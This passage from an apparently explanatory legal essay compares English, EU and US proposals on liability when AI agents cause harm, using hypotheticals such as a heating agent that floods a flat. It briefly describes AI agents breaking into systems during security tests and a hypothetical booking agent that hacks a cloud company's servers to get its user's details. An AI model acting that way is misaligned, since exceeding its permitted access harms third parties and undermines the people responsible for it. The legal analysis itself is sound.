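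The Law Commission would keep the existing defences but update them for digital products, so a developer could still escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered. How much this matters depends on the updates. Under the 1987 Act, the defence depends on what was known when the producer supplied the product, while the new Directive also counts later discoveries, as long as the manufacturer still controls the product. Suppose a developer supplies a heating agent in December 2026, researchers publish the first study of drifting heating agents in October 2027, and the agent floods a flat in January 2028. Under the Directive, the developer would be liable if it still controlled the agent. Under the English rule, if it stayed as it is, the developer might still have a defence, even though it could have corrected the agent after the study was published.

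The proposal for a clearer framework for deciding what counts as a defect could be just as important. The English judges in the hepatitis and hip cases disagreed about whether to consider how easily a producer could have avoided a risk. If the new framework made ease of avoidance relevant, it would help a neighbour who complains that the agent gave no reminder about the water, since a reminder would have been easy to add. It would also help a developer who could have avoided the risk only by not selling the agent.

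The Law Commission also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a risk-sharing mechanism for cases with "exceptional evidential difficulties". Normally, a claimant receives full compensation if a defect is shown to be 60% likely to have caused the damage, and nothing if it is shown to be 40% likely. A risk-sharing rule could instead divide the loss according to the probabilities. Suppose the heating agent's records have been lost, and experts think there is a 40% chance that the agent let the flat freeze and a 60% chance that the boiler broke down. The developer would then pay €8,400 of the neighbour's €21,000 loss. If the chances were reversed, it would pay €12,600 instead of the whole sum. A legislature might prefer a fixed split, which would spare the court from estimating probabilities.

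Such a mechanism, like the Directive's presumptions, would be of little use in the case of the agent that chose frost protection, because nobody disputes what that agent did.

The Law Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass a law. Until then, the neighbour of an English owner would have to prove negligence and would bear the loss if everyone had taken reasonable care.

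### The EU's abandoned rules on fault

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which concerned claims against careless companies. If it had become law, the neighbour might have used it to claim for the €5,000 of client files that the Product Liability Directive excludes. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 for lack of agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes the withdrawal as part of a campaign to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

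The break-ins by AI agents during security tests reopened the argument. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026, the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal of the proposal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that the manufacturer has to pay for the damage. She wants a new liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested something similar for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

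Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that the EU already has a full set of rules in its AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. The European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also said that the Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, points out that since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand information from the companies that make general-purpose models, and to fine them. He also counts Axel Voss, a German from Kokalari's political group, among the members who see gaps in the law, so the disagreement is not simply between left and right.

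Kokalari is right that nobody yet knows how well the new rules work, since the revised Product Liability Directive has not been applied to an AI agent. But the AI Act does not fill the gap that worries her opponents. Although its fines may persuade a developer to be more careful, they do not compensate a company whose records an agent has downloaded.

Van Sparrentak's comparison with a phone charger is also of limited help, because the maker of an exploding charger is liable without proof of carelessness, whereas the proposal Agius Saliba wants back covered claims based on fault. Someone injured by a defective agent will soon be able to sue its manufacturer much as the charger's owner can. A new act would matter more to businesses and to people harmed by models still being tested. If it followed the 2022 proposal, these victims would first have to show that the developer had broken a legal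 duty. If a careful developer's agent filled a gap in its instructions in a way nobody foresaw, there would be no breach, and the victim would still bear the loss.

### American disagreement over existing law

In the United States, the dispute is partly about whether new legislation is necessary. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, think existing liability law would keep people safer than new regulation. On 9 October the administration's new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but it did not say what would happen to companies that refused.

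Existing law does not make clear who must pay when an AI agent causes harm. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, who considers it unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for "what they instruct those models to do". Responsibility is even less clear when an agent fills a gap in its instructions, because the user gave no instruction on that point.

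The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires proof of intent, but when an AI agent breaks into a system, there may be no person who intended it. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that "no one could be liable under current law". The warning is convincing for criminal law but would be too broad if applied to all liability, because a careless developer can still be liable in negligence. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made this point at a Senate hearing on 30 September, saying that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both be used against AI companies.

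### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired that hearing, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the hacking law. They announced their AI Agent Accountability Act the day after the hearing. According to Roll Call, Hawley had earlier described a bill that would hold AI firms responsible for designing agents recklessly and users responsible for deploying them recklessly.

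A fuller description suggests that the standard for developers is lower than recklessness. 葉 (2026) explains in the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that a developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place. An operator would be liable only if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Both could face civil claims and criminal charges, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

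The difference between these standards could decide a case. People are reckless when they are aware of a serious risk and ignore it. A developer that never tested whether its agent could hack might say it was unaware of the risk, but it would have trouble denying that it should have known. A "should have known" standard is close to negligence, which is an unusually low standard for a crime. It would also significantly change civil cases, since the present Act lets some victims sue hackers but rules out claims for the negligent design of software.

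The developer's main defence would be that its safeguards were reasonable. It could also claim that it had no reason to think its agent could hack, although this has been difficult to argue since the summer of 2026, at least for the most capable models. It could not avoid liability by claiming that it didn't expect the particular attack, because the test concerns what the agent can do. In that respect, the bill avoids the arguments about foreseeability that make negligence cases uncertain.

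Suppose the bill applied to Singapore's hypothetical booking agent, which broke into a cloud company's servers to fetch its user's details. The user, Alice, would not be liable because she had no idea the agent would do this. The companies that developed the model and the agent could be liable if they had left out a reasonable safeguard, such as a block on high-impact actions. If they had installed one and it failed in a way no careful developer would have expected, the cloud company and its customers would bear their own losses. The bill would not help the neighbour in the heating example, because turning down the heating is not hacking.

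Reports differ on whether the bill has been introduced. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced it. A day later, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reported only that they had announced plans to do so. Either way, it has little time left, because any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must start again. It also has powerful opponents, since Trump prefers voluntary commitments and most of the other Republicans at Hawley's hearing were more worried about falling behind China.

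### Proposals for liability without fault

Other American proposals would do more for people harmed by an agent when nobody was careless. At the hearing, Ohm suggested making developers and deployers strictly liable when an AI-related cyberattack causes death or serious physical injury. LaCasse reports that he also proposed letting consumers sue them for other losses from such attacks. If an agent broke into a hospital's computers and a patient died, the family would not have to prove that the developer could have prevented it. Ohm's proposals would not cover the neighbour's broken wrist, because no cyberattack caused it.

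Hawley had already introduced a broader bill with another Democrat, Dick Durbin, in September 2025. Their AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, so people could bring product liability claims against their makers, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. This would settle an argument about whether software is a product, but it would not necessarily make developers pay for unforeseeable harm. In claims about a product's design, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A claim based on a missing reminder to turn off the water might meet that test, but one based on a weakness that nobody could have known about would not.

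US Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, goes further in her draft CLAIM Act. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill is also meant to make it easier for third parties to sue. The neighbour downstairs is such a third party, because they never bought the agent or agreed to its terms.

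The developer's liability for the neighbour's €26,000 would depend on whether Trahan's rule also requires a defect. That requirement would matter more to the neighbour than the rule's disregard of reasonable care, because an agent that makes a sensible choice and still floods a flat may have no defect.
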